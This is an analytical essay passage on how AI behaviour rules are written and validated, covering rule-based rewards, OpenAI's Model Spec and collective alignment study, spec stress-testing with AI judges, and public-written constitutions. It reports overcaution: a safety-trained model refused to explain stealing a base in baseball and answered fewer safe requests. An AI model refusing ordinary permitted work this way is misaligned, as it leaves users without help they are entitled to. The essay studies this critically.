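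Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policy, and leave aside how to write a good one. Their validation was close to circular, because they labeled 518 answers themselves, adjusted the judge's prompts by hand to fit those labels, and reported an average accuracy of 93.6% on the same set. According to an appendix, 351 of the answers were for training and 167 for testing. But six of the published accuracies, including 91.2% and 99.6%, are exact multiples of 0.4%, which is one answer out of the 250 refusals in the whole set. They do not fit the 95 refusals in the test part, so the accuracy figures apparently include answers used for tuning.

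Researchers on the team also graded the trained models' answers, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With annotators' safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With the rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on annotators' labels refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball, which anyone can see is a mistake. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, ranked the three models in the same order for safety on another set of prompts, scoring them 85.7%, 98.8% and 95.2%. These results are decent evidence that the rule-based reward made the model follow the policy, but they don't show whether the policy's limits are the ones users want.

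### Longer rules, and more of them in public

OpenAI has since moved from short policies to the Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. A later training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of the company's safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before answering. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The company still revises it, most recently in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

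Anthropic writes the constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The version it published in January 2026 replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways.

When a company publishes its rules for AI behaviour, outsiders can compare them with what people want. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for the main models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

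### A thousand people rank the answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec with the judgments of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the Spec.

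On average, participants agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If agreement was measured on pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Participants disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This check is much more independent than the one on rule-based rewards, because the participants didn't write the Spec and never saw it. But the ranker's success may not be due to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It might have predicted most of the rankings without any rules. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and measuring how much agreement falls.

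A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for suspicion. It turned the same participants' stated criteria into a rubric for each prompt. Scores from these rubrics matched the crowd's overall ranking on only 61% of pairs of the original answers. If the two figures are comparable, OpenAI's ranker predicted people's choices much better than their own criteria did. Perhaps the choices depended partly on qualities nobody thought to write down, such as fluency, which a model trained on preferences would have learned to recognize.

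### What OpenAI changed and what it declined to change

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

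The refusal on political content is defensible. Participants judged one prompt at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored message may object to a million of them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company to preventing manipulation on that scale.

Still, OpenAI reported the 80% agreement as support for its rules and decided for itself which disagreements should count against them. Public judgment is a weak test of a company's rules when the company has that choice. The test would be stronger if the company announced beforehand what kind of disagreement would lead it to change the rules.

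OpenAI also didn't ask participants about the final proposals. One of its methods had a model suggest edits to the Spec and kept those that raised agreement with the crowd's rankings. Measuring the gain on those same rankings would give too optimistic a result, as EvalGen's report card did, so the edits need testing on new people and new prompts.

### Three judges reading one Spec

Other readers of the Spec might have ranked the answers differently than the ranker did. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much readers differ. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values, such as doing what the user asks and being honest about business risks. Three judges then read the whole Spec and decided whether OpenAI's models had complied with it.

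| Judge | Share of 5,000 answers flagged as non-compliant or ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% |
| o3 | 35.5% |

Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult requests, so the judges would presumably agree more on ordinary ones.

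One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. Of the two AI judges, o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude flagged it for sacrificing accuracy by leaving out well-established theories. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude accepted the answer, but o3 flagged it for not including a disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights.

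For some requests, any response broke a rule in the Spec. Refusing a possibly dangerous request broke the rule about assuming good intentions, while helping broke a safety rule. All five OpenAI models failed on 5.1% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 1.1% of requests picked at random. A judge can't resolve such a contradiction by reading more carefully, so OpenAI has to decide which rule comes first.

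The rules can also be too coarse to separate a good answer from a poor one. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges marked all the responses as compliant. A reward based only on compliance would not train a policy to prefer the more helpful refusals.

### Principles written by the public

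*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had the public write the rules, whereas OpenAI asked people about answers and worked back from their responses to its rules. The 1,002 US adults who took part proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or impossible to apply in training, which left 275.

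To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and calculated

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 95% of A and 50% of B support has 80% support overall, but its consensus score is only 0.48. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would get in. (The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.)

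*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority if the sorting identifies it as a group. But with only two groups, a religious minority or people with a particular disability would probably be spread across both, and their objections would barely lower the share of either group that agrees.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. Participants put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Some of the overlap may come from the 21 example statements the researchers supplied at the start, seven of which came from Anthropic's principles. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, since participants added so many statements of their own.

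They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two did equally well on math and language tests, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. They also didn't ask the members of the public who wrote the principles whether the resulting model behaved as they had hoped.

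### How much weight public judgment can bear

The best reason to consult the public is that most people have no stake in defending the company's rules. The company's staff can check whether a model follows the rules, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the rules are good. Another argument is that consulting the public makes the rules more legitimate, even when it doesn't improve them. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI systems should follow principles people widely consider fair, and that a fair process can win acceptance even from people who disagree with the result.

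However, the answer depends on who takes part. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. A third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 people each. A percentage based on 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the study would probably have missed a moderate difference between two countries such as Kenya and Japan.

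Public judgment also depends on the question people are asked. Huang and colleagues asked for general principles, and people asked for impartiality. The resulting model more often declined to give political opinions, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to the views of every US political group. A researcher who scored the model on how closely it matched public opinion would have marked it down for being impartial, as the public had asked. In OpenAI's study, people could rank only the four answers they saw, all written by language models, so they could not choose an answer they would have liked better.

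The public may also miss harms that experts recognize. In the study of replies to troubled Reddit users, lay raters often missed endorsements that the clinically trained raters identified. The public could likewise miss large-scale political persuasion, because no single conversation reveals it. Relying on experts doesn't fully solve the problem, since the three psychiatrists disagreed with one another. It makes sense to ask experts to predict harms and the public to say which risks are worth taking, but many questions involve both kinds of judgment.

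### When the combined answer suits nobody

Even a perfect sample leaves the problem of combining people's views. In this invented example, three groups of equal size vote on three rules.

| | Write erotica for adults | Write one-sided political essays | Criticize conspiracy theories bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

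Each rule wins two-thirds of the vote, but no group wants all three. If each group cares most about the rule it opposes, everyone may dislike the resulting model. Group-aware consensus would avoid this by rejecting all three rules, since for each rule there is a group in which nobody agrees with it. The company would then have to decide what the model does.

Something similar happened with the rubrics Hitzig and colleagues built. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a short version of each rubric with up to four compatible criteria, and the one for this prompt contains neither of these two. They acknowledge that the short versions often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

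The longer rubrics keep the conflicting criteria, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. Another formula would produce a different reward from the same ratings.

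The rubrics were tested on new answers with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Their scores matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, including among the new participants, and matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A company that published only the second figure would overstate how well its reward reflects what individual users want.

Keeping the groups' scores separate would show which groups each rule disadvantages. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several default behaviors for people with different values. That could work for tone or erotica, where one adult's choice has little effect on anyone else. It would not settle the dispute over tailored political messages, because recipients have no say in the sender's settings.
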